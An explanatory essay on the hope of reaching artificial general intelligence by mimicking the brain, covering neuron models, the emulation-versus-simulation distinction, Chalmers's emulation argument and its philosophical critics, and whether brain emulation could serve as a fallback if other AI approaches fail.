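# The hope of reaching artificial general intelligence by building machines that mimic the brain

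## What "mimicking the brain" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine with roughly the range of intellectual abilities that a human has. Many people who expect AGI think engineers could build it by copying or imitating the brain, even if every other approach to AI stalled. They reason that human brains are physical objects with general intelligence, so a machine that does what a brain does ought to have it too.

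How realistic that hope is depends on what "mimic" means. People use the word for photo-sorting software loosely inspired by neuroscience, and also for a hypothetical computer model of one person's brain that includes every neuron. Success with the software is weak evidence that such a model would succeed.

### Neurons, spikes and wiring

AGI is usually contrasted with narrow AI, which does one task or a few related tasks and cannot apply its skill to others. A chess program, for example, can't read an X-ray. People still argue about where today's large language models fall.

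The brain's basic unit is the neuron, a cell with a voltage across its outer membrane. Signals from other neurons push that voltage up or down. If it climbs high enough, the neuron produces a spike, an electrical pulse lasting about a thousandth of a second, which travels on to other neurons. A synapse is the junction where one neuron acts on another. Synapses differ in strength, some excite and some inhibit, and many change with experience. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them.

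The number of neurons varies enormously between species. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons and 6,200 synapses, an adult fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and a human has about 86 billion neurons, according to *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website of a survey of the field (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025).

### Two simplified neurons

Most current AI runs on something much simpler than a cell. An artificial neuron takes some numbers $x_i$, multiplies each by a weight $w_i$, adds a constant $b$, and passes the total through a function $f$:

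$$y = f\left(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\right)$$

The weights stand in for synapses. Suppose the inputs are 1 and 2, the weights are 0.6 and −0.2, $b$ is 0.1, and $f$ is a common function that keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The total is 0.6 − 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the output is 0.3. If the second weight were −0.5, the total would be −0.3 and the output would be 0. Training a network mostly means slightly adjusting a very large number of such weights, over and over, until the outputs become useful.

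There is no time in that equation, and there are no spikes. The leaky integrate-and-fire model has both. Gerstner, Kistler, Naud and Paninski derive it in *Integrate-And-Fire Models*, a section of their textbook *Neuronal Dynamics* (2014), by treating the membrane as a leaky capacitor: incoming current charges it up, and the charge slowly seeps away. The spikes of a given neuron all have much the same shape, so the shape can't carry information, and the model keeps only the moment at which each spike occurs. Write $u$ for the voltage, $u_{\text{rest}}$ for its resting value, $R$ for the membrane's resistance, $I(t)$ for the incoming current and $\tau$ for the time constant of the leak. Then

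$$\tau \frac{du}{dt} = -(u - u_{\text{rest}}) + R\,I(t), \qquad \text{with a spike and a reset whenever } u \text{ reaches the threshold } \vartheta$$

A typical $\tau$ is around 10 milliseconds. Take a resting voltage of −70 millivolts, a threshold of −50, and a reset to −70 after each spike. Now apply a steady current strong enough to lift the voltage by 30 millivolts if nothing interrupted it. After $t$ milliseconds the voltage stands $30(1 - e^{-t/10})$ above rest, and it reaches the 20 millivolts it needs after about 11 milliseconds. The neuron fires, resets and starts again, which makes about 91 spikes a second. A weaker current, worth 18 millivolts, levels off at −52 and never produces a spike at all. (Real neurons also need a moment to recover. *Integrate and fire*, a New York University teaching handout, uses 4 milliseconds as its example, which would cut the rate here to about 67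 a second.)

In this model, whether a neuron fires depends on the timing of its incoming spikes. Each spike in this example instantly raises the voltage by 12 millivolts, which is far more than a typical synapse does but keeps the arithmetic simple. Two spikes 2 milliseconds apart bring the neuron almost 22 millivolts above rest, and it fires. If they come 50 milliseconds apart, the effect of the first has leaked away before the second arrives, and the neuron doesn't fire.

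Modellers call this a point neuron because it represents the whole cell as a single point with one voltage. It leaves out the cell's branching dendrites and most of its chemistry.

### From borrowing an idea to copying a brain

The loosest kind of mimicry is brain-inspired AI, which borrows an idea from neuroscience but is not claimed to work as the brain does. Examples in the review *Bridging Brains and Machines* (2025) include neural networks, reinforcement learning (training by reward, which grew out of research on animal conditioning) and pruning, where engineers delete a network's least important connections much as a growing brain removes weak synapses. Neural networks and reinforcement learning together produced a program that beat the best human Go players, but the program was still narrow AI. A comparison table in *Towards Neurocognitive-Inspired Intelligence* (2025) describes brain-inspired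 systems as looking like the brain without thinking like it.

Claiming inspiration from the brain is also easy. Brad Aimone, who works on brain-like computing at Sandia National Laboratories, complains in *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) that people have long been able to take "toy ideas" about cognition and find some justification for them in the brain's complexity. That seems right, because so much goes on in a brain that almost any algorithm resembles some part of it. Aimone thinks connectomes and better recordings now let researchers test such ideas and discard the bad ones.

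Brain-like AGI, a stricter notion, would be a general machine that runs the same kinds of algorithm as the brain and is intelligent for the same reasons, without being a copy of any particular person. Its builders could take the algorithms from neuroscience or discover them independently, and they would not have to model individual cells. For example, if part of the brain learns by comparing its predictions with what then happens, ordinary code that learns that way would count as the same kind of algorithm.

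Feather, Khosla and colleagues (2025) point out in *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* that the field has no agreed criterion for calling a machine "brain-like". Over the decades neuroscientists have offered predictive coding, sparse coding (few neurons active at once), energy efficiency and other principles as what a brain fundamentally does, and each yields a different standard. Feather and colleagues propose that a model should match the brain in both behaviour and internal activity, with any remaining gap no larger than the gap between one brain and another. This sets a clear endpoint, but researchers still have to choose how to measure similarity, and a model could pass on one measure and fail on another.

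Whole brain emulation, known in science fiction as uploading, is the most literal form of mimicry. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), the roadmap that gave the field much of its vocabulary, describes scanning the structure of a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original.

Daniel Eth made a similar distinction in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), which compares the safety of different routes to AGI. He separates "de novo" AGI, where programmers devise the algorithms from scratch, from "neuromorphic" AGI, where they study the human brain and copy key features of its architecture, and from whole brain emulation. According to Eth, de novo AGI requires computing hardware and AI research, while neuromorphic AGI requires hardware and a conceptual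 understanding of how the brain produces intelligence. Emulation can work with less of that understanding, but it requires far more detailed knowledge of the brain and presumably more hardware.

His categories don't exactly match the terms above. Most brain-inspired AI counts as de novo, since its designers treat the brain as one source of ideas among others. Brain-like AGI is at the demanding end of his neuromorphic category, which he defines as only loosely based on the brain. He also mentions simulating a generic human brain, rather than a particular person's, which falls between neuromorphic AGI and emulation.

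### Simulation and emulation

People often use "simulation" and "emulation" as synonyms, which causes a good deal of confusion about copying brains. The full *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli et al.) distinguishes them, following Sandberg and Bostrom. A simulation matches a system's outputs, while an emulation does so by reproducing their internal causes at a chosen level of biological detail.

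Sandberg and Bostrom put this formally in a footnote. Let a brain have a state $x$ that changes from one moment to the next under inputs $I$, and let its outputs $O$ depend on that state:

$$x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), \qquad O(t) = g(x(t))$$

A model has its own rules, $F$ for how its state changes and $G$ for its outputs. The model is a simulation if it gives the same outputs as the brain for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It is an emulation if $F$ also matches the brain's rule $f$ once each state of the model is paired with a state of the brain. No model could strictly meet this standard, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and tiny errors then grow without limit. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's noise.

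Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model can convincingly reproduce the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would find the memory trace, or report that there was none. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, so the language model cannot recover what the writer left out.

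They also set minimum requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must cover approximately all the neurons, take its wiring from an accurate synapse-by-synapse connectome, include the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons, and run at the timescale of spikes. The threshold for "all" differs slightly between sources. For a whole brain, it is 90% of the neurons in the full report, and 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume on the website. A model that meets these requirements is only a candidate, and researchers still have to compare its predictions with a real brain to determine whether it is faithful.

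The definition of emulation depends on the phrase "chosen level of detail", but it does not settle which properties of a brain are relevant. Sandberg and Bostrom call this a crucial issue.

### Three awkward cases

A deep neural network consists of many layers of artificial neurons. Its wiring is not measured from a brain, so it is not a brain emulation. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the survey, likens AI to glass that sparkles like a diamond and brain emulation to a diamond grown in a laboratory. That is a fair description of the parts, but it leaves out activity. According to Feather and colleagues, models on common vision benchmarks now predict recordings from a high-level visual area in macaques about 90% as well as one animal's recordings predict another's, but the best models fall far short of that mark in the primate dorsomedial frontal cortex.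 So a deep network is brain-inspired by design and can turn out to be partly brain-like by measurement, at least for vision. Feather and colleagues take the high scores as a sign that the field needs harder benchmarks.

Spiking circuits make a chip look more like a brain, but they reveal little about how closely it copies one. *From Simulating to Duplicating the Brain*, a philosophy paper on such hardware, gives two examples. In 1991 Mahowald and Douglas built an analog circuit that responded to an input current with the same pattern of spikes as a neuron from the neocortex, and large systems such as SpiNNaker2 now have up to 10 million hardware neurons, about as many as a zebrafish brain. Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who works on emulation, said in a 2014 interview, MIRI's *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, that "spiking neural network" names a type of abstraction and doesn't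 indicate how much data anyone has collected from a brain. Ten million spiking units with invented wiring are brain-inspired hardware, but the same chip might meet the minimum standard for an emulation of a fruit fly if it were loaded with the fly's measured connectome and the right cell types. Biological realism doesn't guarantee a better match either. Feather and colleagues note that spiking networks often predict neural responses and behaviour less well than ordinary deep networks do.

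The philosophy paper adds another category, the duplicate, which must share the brain's relevant physical properties and causal processes as well as its mathematics. By that definition, even a perfect emulation on an ordinary digital computer would be only a simulation. The distinction matters to philosophers who think consciousness depends on a system's physical makeup, but it matters much less for AGI, which is defined only by what a machine can do.

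A language model can also be trained to imitate one person. Using the person's emails, recorded calls and thirty years of photographs as well as a diary would improve the imitation, perhaps enough to fool the family. The model would still be a simulation, because nothing in its training requires it to work the way that person's brain does. If it turned out to be very capable, that would be evidence in favour of language models, but it wouldn't show whether mimicking the brain can lead to general intelligence.

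### Which meanings the hope needs

Brain-inspired AI can't support the claim that mimicking the brain is a fallback. Nearly all modern AI is brain-inspired to some degree, so if every other approach had failed, most brain-inspired AI would have failed too. There is also no particular reason to expect a system that copies one or two features of the brain to share whatever makes the brain general.

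That leaves brain-like AGI and whole brain emulation, and only one of them has to work for the hope to be realized. They can fail for different reasons, since a team building brain-like AGI could have all the data it wanted and never understand the brain's algorithms, while an emulation team could understand its method perfectly and be unable to measure enough of the brain.

Reaching artificial general intelligence through emulation doesn't require special chips or a copy of a particular person's brain, though people associate both with emulation. A generic human brain would do. But the emulation would have to be able to learn, which the definitions don't require. The list of conditions for a minimal emulation doesn't mention synapses that change with experience, so a model could satisfy it and never learn anything new. A human brain copied to that standard would be scientifically remarkable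 but would fall well short of human abilities.

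## The argument that a brain-like machine must be possible

People often call the brain an existence proof for AGI because it shows that about 1.4 kilograms of matter, arranged in the right way, can be generally intelligent.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), turned this thought into an explicit argument, which he calls the emulation argument. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is close to AGI. In paraphrase, the argument runs:

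1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will be able to emulate that machine before long.
3. An emulation of it will be an AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.

Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries. He considers this conservative, because many of the enthusiasts he cites expected results within decades.

A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers gives disasters, disinclination and active prevention as examples. A nuclear war might destroy the necessary industry, or governments might ban the research. If every obstacle counted as a defeater, the prediction would be almost impossible to refute, but Chalmers doesn't count a lack of ability. If nobody could ever measure a brain well enough to emulate it, the second premise would be false. He admits that the line is blurry and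 that a shortage of resources could fall on either side of it. This is a problem for brain emulation because nobody knows how much it would cost.

He defends the premises only briefly. He says that every organ in the body appears to be a machine, in the sense of a complex system of "law-governed parts interacting in a law-governed way", and he sees no reason to treat the brain as an exception. He uses "emulation" to mean a simulation of the brain's internal processes detailed enough to replicate its approximate patterns of behaviour, which is somewhat looser than Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition. He adds that a system with approximately human patterns of behaviour would be an AI.

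He offers two reasons for thinking people will be able to emulate the brain. The first is that if a computer can simulate microscopic physical processes as closely as anyone likes, it can emulate any machine by simulating the physics of its parts. If correct, this shows that emulation is possible, but not when it will happen. The second is that people have steadily got better at understanding and simulating biological systems, with no limit in sight. His claim that emulation will come "before long" depends entirely on extrapolating this trend.

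### Is the brain a machine?

Chalmers uses "machine" in a very broad sense that includes a heart and presumably a thunderstorm. Anyone who denies that the brain is a machine in this sense has to hold that part of what it does isn't mechanical. This usually means accepting a strong form of dualism, in which a non-physical mind acts on the brain and changes what people say and do. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for this one. He also points out that people might be able to emulate or artificially create even a non-physical process. He doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

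The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that a theorem of Kurt Gödel's proves the mind is more than a machine. Lucas took a machine to be "a concrete instantiation of a formal system", in a passage that *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) quotes. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for deriving theorems. Gödel showed that for any consistent system $F$ that can do simple arithmetic, one can construct a sentence $G$ that amounts to "$F$ cannot prove $G$". If $F$ proved $G$, it would contradict itself, so a consistent $F$ can't prove $G$. That is what $G$ states, so $G$ is true. A human can follow this reasoning and see that $G$ is true, while a machine that embodies $F$ can never derive it. Lucas concluded that no human is such a machine.

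The usual reply is that the reasoning shows only that $G$ is true *if* $F$ is consistent. A reasonably strong $F$ can also prove that conditional, but it can't prove its own consistency, and people are in no better position. To outdo the machine, a mathematician would have to know that the formal system describing her own reasoning is consistent, and people often contradict themselves.

Applying the argument to emulations also raises a problem. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* distinguishes the computer from the artificial subject that depends on it. This distinction matters for a copied brain because the software would update millions of voltages without an arithmetical error, yet the emulated person might still say that seven times eight is fifty-four. The rules that govern the simulated neurons are therefore not a list of what the person believes about mathematics, and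 Gödel's theorem puts no special limit on what that person could come to understand.

The physicist Roger Penrose accepted a version of the Gödel argument and, to explain it, proposed that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that his own argument doesn't require an AI to be a computer. If brains use non-algorithmic physics, engineers could build a device that uses the same physics.

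That reply preserves the possibility of an artificial mind, but it changes the project. Chalmers's physics-based reason for expecting emulation was that computers can simulate microscopic processes arbitrarily closely. If Penrose is right, they can't, and researchers would have to build a new kind of physical device instead of writing software. Nobody has even a rough design for one, and few people who hope to copy the brain have such a device in mind.

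Hubert Dreyfus, another philosopher, argued in 1972 that the brain, unlike the AI programs of his day, doesn't work by following explicit rules about symbols. Chalmers again answers that the brain may still be a mechanical system that relies on lower-level processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units. Here the reply doesn't weaken the case for a brain-like machine, because ordinary computers already run artificial neural networks. Dreyfus had a good case against programming intelligence as a set of rules, but it doesn't apply to emulating neurons.

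*Minding the gap between artificial and human computers* (Kirkpatrick, 2025) raises a related objection. Kirkpatrick argues that mathematicians invented the theory of computability to be deliberately narrower than human thought, and that engineers then built computers to fit it. Kirkpatrick points to proofs of theorems that lie outside the logic of artificial computers, and to neurons whose functions are more complex than a transistor's, and concludes that devices able to replicate people would need a new computing paradigm. Like Penrose, Kirkpatrick allows that an artificial brain may be possible, but not one that runs on existing kinds of computer.

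### Could anyone model a brain well enough?

The most ambitious attack on the idea of emulating a brain comes from the philosopher Barry Smith and Jobst Landgrebe, who trained in medicine and biochemistry and runs an AI software company. In the second edition of their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2025), they argue that AGI is impossible for mathematical reasons. Among the book's reviewers, Simon (2023) calls it formidable and its central argument original, while the computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), thinks the argument fails.

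Landgrebe and Smith deny that the brain is a machine, by which they mean something that computes numerical outputs from a mathematical model. They are strict materialists. Their objection is that the brain is a complex system, which mathematics can capture only partly. Such a system evolves, depends on its context, never settles into equilibrium and has no fixed space of possible states. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare the best possible computer emulation of the mind to a weather forecast, which emulates the weather only partly.

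Part of their case concerns ergodicity. A process is ergodic if the average over one long history equals the average over many parallel histories. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow an example of a non-ergodic process. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal chances. The average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, so the average wealth of a large crowd of gamblers grows by 5% a round. But a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 0.9, so a typical gambler loses about 5% a round. If everyone starts with $100, after 100 rounds the typical gambler has about 52 cents, while the crowd's expected average is about $13,150 because a few gamblers win enormous amounts.

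Machine learning assumes that the data a system receives in use come from the same distribution as its training data. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic and keeps producing situations that no past sample covers, so good performance in training doesn't guarantee good performance in use. This objection applies mainly to systems that learn from examples of behaviour. A team emulating a brain would try to measure the structure that produces the behaviour, so the objection doesn't directly apply to it.

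Their reply to the argument from physics does. That argument rests on the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch proposed in 1985: a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. (Deutsch had to introduce the quantum computer for this, because ordinary computers can't meet the standard for quantum systems in his strict sense.) In quantum mechanics, a closed system that starts in state $\psi(0)$ is later in the state

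$$\psi(t) = e^{-iHt/\hbar}\,\psi(0)$$

where $H$ describes the energies and interactions of everything in the system and $\hbar$ is a constant of nature. If a brain obeys this equation, a universal quantum computer could in principle work out what it will do next.

Landgrebe and Smith make three objections. The first is that the principle is an unproven conjecture about physics. The second is that using the equation requires knowing $H$ and $\psi(0)$. For a brain, that means knowing the interactions and exact starting state of roughly $10^{26}$ particles, as well as the surroundings with which the brain constantly exchanges energy and information. The third is that even a perfect simulation would reproduce only one possible history of one brain and wouldn't predict an open-ended environment.

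The point about prediction is weak. A living person's brain also has only one history, and nobody has a predictive model of the whole environment. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. An exact simulation of a brain ought to have the same ability.

The point about measurement is much stronger. The brain's $10^{26}$ particles come to more than a million billion for each of its 86 billion neurons. Chalmers's argument from physics guarantees success only for a simulation at roughly the level of particles, which nobody could set up. Actual emulation projects aim to model neurons and synapses, where the measurements are at least imaginable, but the laws of physics don't guarantee that a model that omits so much will behave like a brain. Neuroscientists would have to find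 out how much detail a model can omit.

Rapaport's main complaint is that Landgrebe and Smith confuse two kinds of impossibility. Scientists may lack a mathematical method for modelling complex systems now, which he calls an "Epistemic Cannot", or such a method may be impossible in principle, which he calls a "Logical Cannot". Landgrebe and Smith claim that the method is impossible in principle, but most of their evidence supports only the claim that scientists lack one now. They compare their result to the proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. But that proof derives a contradiction from the assumption that such a program exists, and Landgrebe and Smith derive no such contradiction. They reply that the necessary mathematics would have to be a bigger advance than calculus was, and cite Feynman and Heisenberg as having ruled it out. Rapaport is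 unimpressed by the appeal to authority, and observes that prehistoric hunter-gatherers couldn't have imagined calculus either.

He seems right about this, but his reply gives Chalmers little support. It shows that nobody has proved emulation impossible, which is much weaker than showing that people will be able to do it.

Rapaport also doubts that a perfect model is necessary. People crash cars, miss puns and respond badly in emergencies, yet they count as generally intelligent. Any model leaves things out, and he suggests that an agent has to ignore most of the world to act at all. The weather comparison arguably supports him. A computer model can't predict whether it will rain in Paris on a particular day next year, but it can produce a year of plausible weather. Similarly, an emulation used for AGI would need to behave like some competent person, but it wouldn't need to predict what one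 particular person will say next Tuesday.

Landgrebe and Smith would answer that brains tolerate very little interference. They mention neurological disease, psychiatric illness and intoxication, in which a partial disturbance is enough to impair a person's functioning. An approximate emulation might therefore be permanently impaired, like an intoxicated brain. But healthy brains differ from one another in many details and can all think, so some errors must be harmless, though neither side has shown which ones.

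Language offers a partial test of how far an imperfect model can go. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), Landgrebe and Smith argued that no mathematical model of human dialogue is possible, so no program could emulate it and AGI is impossible. Their later book claimed that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any conversation. In 2023 Rapaport remarked that ChatGPT arguably does respond that way, though he denies that it understands what it says. Landgrebe and Smith now treat language models as partial models and attribute much of their apparent success to flawed benchmarks, while conceding that a flawed benchmark doesn't show the ability is absent. Fluent chatbots provide little evidence about whether anyone can emulate a brain, but they do count against the assumption that a machine can't reproduce much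 of a complex human ability without an adequate theory of it.

Landgrebe and Smith argue against the possibility of AGI, but they agree with the most committed believers in brain emulation that a software emulation of the human neurocognitive system is "the only way" to engineer human-level intelligence. Chalmers expects that learning or artificial evolution could work too. Rapaport compares Landgrebe and Smith's reasoning to proving that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough. If other methods can produce AGI, their general case against it fails, but their doubts about emulation remain.

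### Would an emulation be intelligent?

John Searle's objection is that even a working emulation of the brain wouldn't understand anything. In his thought experiment from *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for matching Chinese symbols to other Chinese symbols. His answers look exactly like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concludes that running a program is never enough for understanding, because a program deals only with the shapes of symbols.

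Some of Searle's critics proposed what he calls the brain simulator reply. They argue that a program reproducing the actual sequence of neuron firings in a Chinese speaker's brain would understand Chinese, because denying this would mean denying that the speaker does. Searle responds by imagining a man who operates a huge system of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in the speaker's brain. The man looks up which valves to turn, and the resulting "firings" produce the correct Chinese answer. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese, and he finds it absurd to suppose that the two together do. In his view, the simulator copies the pattern of firing but not the causal powers that let a real brain produce understanding.

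Defenders of emulation can reasonably ask why the man's ignorance matters, since he is doing the work of the neurons and no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's head understands Chinese. Searle anticipates this objection and imagines the man doing all the "firings" in his head, so that the whole system is inside him. This answers the objection only if a person cannot contain a process that understands something he doesn't, and people's intuitions about that differ sharply.

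AGI is a matter of abilities, though, and Searle grants at the outset that his pipes give the right answers. Chalmers takes this way out. For the purposes of the argument, he stipulates that intelligence means behaviour and dispositions to behave, and he notes that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious. (Elsewhere in the paper he argues that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same important mental features too.)

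Searle treats the brain as proof that artificial thinking is possible, but he rejects software as a way to achieve it. In his view, a machine can obviously think, because people are thinking machines. He argues that an artefact with neurons, axons and dendrites sufficiently like ours could think too, since anyone who duplicates the causes can duplicate the effects. He leaves open whether some other chemistry would also work.

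Chalmers groups Ned Block with Searle, but Block's objection counts less against emulation than against other kinds of mimicry. Block's 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism* defends the view that two systems could be exactly alike in all their actual and potential behaviour and still differ in whether that behaviour is intelligent, because intelligence depends on the information processing that produces the behaviour. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would, essentially by looking up stored replies. A reply to Block, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour instead of its inner processes. Even if Block is right, an emulation has a better claim to intelligence by his standard than a program that only imitates what people say, because the emulation reproduces the brain's own processing.

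A cruder objection is that a model of something is never the thing itself. Searle remarks that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. Colin Hales, an engineer and neuroscientist, makes the same objection in The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston*, noting that someone who flies from Melbourne to London in a flight simulator is still in Melbourne. Hales thinks AGI researchers have spent decades expecting simulations to produce the real thing and wondering why they haven't succeeded.

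The comparison works for rain and travel, where we want wet ground or a passenger in another city, but less well where we want information. A simulated pocket calculator really adds, and a chess program's moves are legal moves in a real game. Rapaport argues for this reason that emulations of cognition can be real cognition. If people want an AGI to produce proofs, plans, designs and instructions to a robot arm, a simulated brain could supply them.

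Hales proposes building inorganic brain tissue from the materials of the chip industry, using both the electrical spikes and the electromagnetic fields found in real brains. He would make the tissue first and work out the theory afterwards, as the Wright brothers did with flight. He may be right that the fields matter. If they do, software that ignored them would get the behaviour noticeably wrong. That would be a reason to add the fields to the model, but his general point about simulation wouldn't follow.

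Defining intelligence by behaviour therefore lets the argument avoid Searle's objection. But the emulation must then match human performance in conversation, in learning and in unfamiliar situations, and we cannot establish by definition whether a model we could build would do so.

### From "possible" to "soon"

If the objections fail, the emulation argument gives good grounds for thinking that a machine with human-level intelligence is possible in principle, but it doesn't provide a method or put a limit on the cost. Chalmers mentions simulating the brain neuron by neuron, but his argument leaves open whether a model at that level would be good enough. Simulating physics "arbitrarily closely" could require a computer that nobody could ever afford to build. The only date he gives is "within centuries", which comes from extrapolating scientific progress.

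An existence proof can be sound and still be of little practical help. The Sun shows that nuclear fusion can release vast amounts of energy, but it does so with a mass no engineer can reproduce, and it gives little guidance on running a fusion power station on Earth.

The brain's existence doesn't particularly favour copying brains. Alongside the emulation argument, Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and much faster. Critics can reply that evolution may have needed enormous luck or a history too complicated to repeat. But if the argument works, it supports artificial evolution at least as much as emulation. Chalmers says his arguments don't show how AI will first arrive. He adds that every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult, and he suspected in 2010 that finding the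 right algorithms would be harder than getting fast enough hardware.

Popular versions of the argument tend to omit these qualifications. Pennachin and Goertzel, two AGI researchers whom Rapaport quotes, described AGI in 2007 as "merely an engineering problem", though they added that it was a very difficult one. Even opponents such as Landgrebe and Smith write, in their 2023 paper, that if the mind were just a machine, emulating it would only be a matter of time. That doesn't follow in Chalmers's sense of "machine". A thunderstorm is made of law-governed parts, but nobody thinks that emulating a particular one down to the last droplet is only a matter of time.

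Writing in VentureBeat, the technologist Byron Reese reports that all but four of the more than one hundred AI experts he interviewed for a podcast told him that AGI is possible. They usually reasoned that people are machines with general intelligence, so it must be possible to build others. By contrast, only about 15% of the general audiences he speaks to say that they are machines. Reese himself is sceptical that people are machines, but he grants that if they are, AGI "isn't merely possible, but inevitable". However, AGI is inevitable only if people will find a method, be able to afford it and choose to use it, and none of that follows from people being made of physical parts. Reese's guests largely agreed that people are machines but still disagreed widely about when AGI would arrive, with forecasts ranging from 5 to 500 years.

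## Whether copying the brain would still work if other AI fails

In a 2019 essay for the magazine of Jerónimo Martins, a Portuguese food retailer, the computer scientist Arlindo Oliveira presented copying the brain as a last resort. "If everything else fails", wrote Oliveira, then president of Instituto Superior Técnico in Lisbon, people may still manage to reproduce a brain's workings closely in software. (The online essay has no byline, but the magazine issue, Jerónimo Martins' *Deep* (2019), lists Oliveira as a contributor, and Instituto Superior Técnico's *In the Media*, a list of his press appearances, includes the essay.)

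Oliveira says only that people *may* be able to do this. The fallback claim is stronger: copying or imitating the brain *will* still work if every other approach to AGI fails. It applies only to cases where researchers have tried everything else without success. The brain route might have a very poor chance in those cases even if its chance overall is decent.

### How much a second route adds

Nick Bostrom makes a weaker claim in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), which is about machines or other minds that greatly exceed human abilities. He describes several routes to such minds, including AI, brain emulation and improvements to human biology. The online discussion guide *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* summarises him as saying that having several possible paths makes people more likely to reach superintelligence. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, an article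 published in The Conversation the same year, he wrote that several paths should lead there eventually, but nobody knows which will do so first.

It's hard to disagree that an extra route helps, since adding one can't reduce the chance that at least one works. But it may not help much. Let $A$ be the success of other AI and $B$ the success of the brain route, meaning either emulation or brain-like AGI. Then

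$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(\text{not } A) \times P(B \mid \text{not } A)$$

The last term is the chance that the brain route works given that other AI has failed. Suppose, for illustration, that other AI has a 0.6 chance of success and the brain route has a 0.2 chance. If the two are independent, the brain route's chance is still 0.2 after other AI fails, so the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. If its chance after other AI fails is only 0.05, the total is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.62. Someone who fully believes the fallback claim would put the last term close to 1, which would bring the total close to 1 too.

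In the 5% case, the brain route still has a 20% chance of succeeding overall, but 18 of those 20 percentage points fall in worlds where other AI also works and nobody needs a fallback. Similarly, a second electric heater helps if the first one breaks, but not if the power goes out.

### Why other AI might fail

Which figure is nearer the truth depends on what would cause other AI to fail.

Other approaches to AGI might fail for lack of computing power, in which case brain emulation would probably fail too. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a strategy memo based mainly on the emulation survey by Zanichelli and colleagues, estimates that one human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip common in AI data centres, and would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour to run. These numbers are best treated as orders of magnitude,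 because the memo was written with extensive use of the language model Claude, including for the rough calculations. If engineers couldn't afford enough computing to reach AGI by other means, they would be unlikely to afford an emulation.

Brain-like AGI might still be possible if computing were scarce. Oliveira complained that deep learning systems, unlike people, don't generalise well from small amounts of data. A machine that learned as efficiently as a child might need much less computing to train. But this would help only if the efficiency comes from the brain's algorithms and carries over to silicon. It might not carry over, because an algorithm that suits living tissue could run very slowly on a chip.

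Emulation looks much more promising if other AI failed because researchers never found the right algorithms, even though computers were powerful enough. Bostrom says that emulation would need very sophisticated technology but "no new deep theoretical breakthrough", because a team could copy the machinery of intelligence without knowing why it works. This is the strongest argument for the fallback claim because it gives a specific reason emulation might succeed where programmers had failed.

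But emulation requires some theory too. The memo divides the work into scanning, or recording how a particular brain is wired, and "functionalization", or finding the rules by which neurons respond to inputs and change over time. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how a neuron responds over milliseconds, but they know much less about how synapses change over hours and days. This is partly because the microscopes that can resolve synapses destroy the tissue, so researchers can examine each sample only once. Without rules for how synapses change, an emulation's synapses would stay fixed. The minimum standard for emulation allows this, but the memo suggests that such an emulation might behave plausibly for only seconds or minutes.

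If other AI failed because nobody worked out how to make a machine keep learning throughout its life, an emulation team would face a version of the same problem at the level of synapses and molecules. Its one advantage would be that it could look for the answer by experiment, since researchers can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them and measure what changes. According to the memo, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many a team would need.

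Brain-like AGI is a worse fallback than emulation if other AI fails, because it needs the algorithms that researchers couldn't find. Neuroscience might supply them, and Bostrom speculated in 2014 that perhaps only a few more basic principles remained to be discovered. But AI researchers regularly borrow ideas from neuroscience, so if a few principles had been enough, someone would probably have used them to make other AI work. Its failure would therefore suggest that the missing algorithms are numerous, hard to recognise, or dependent on the details of real cells.

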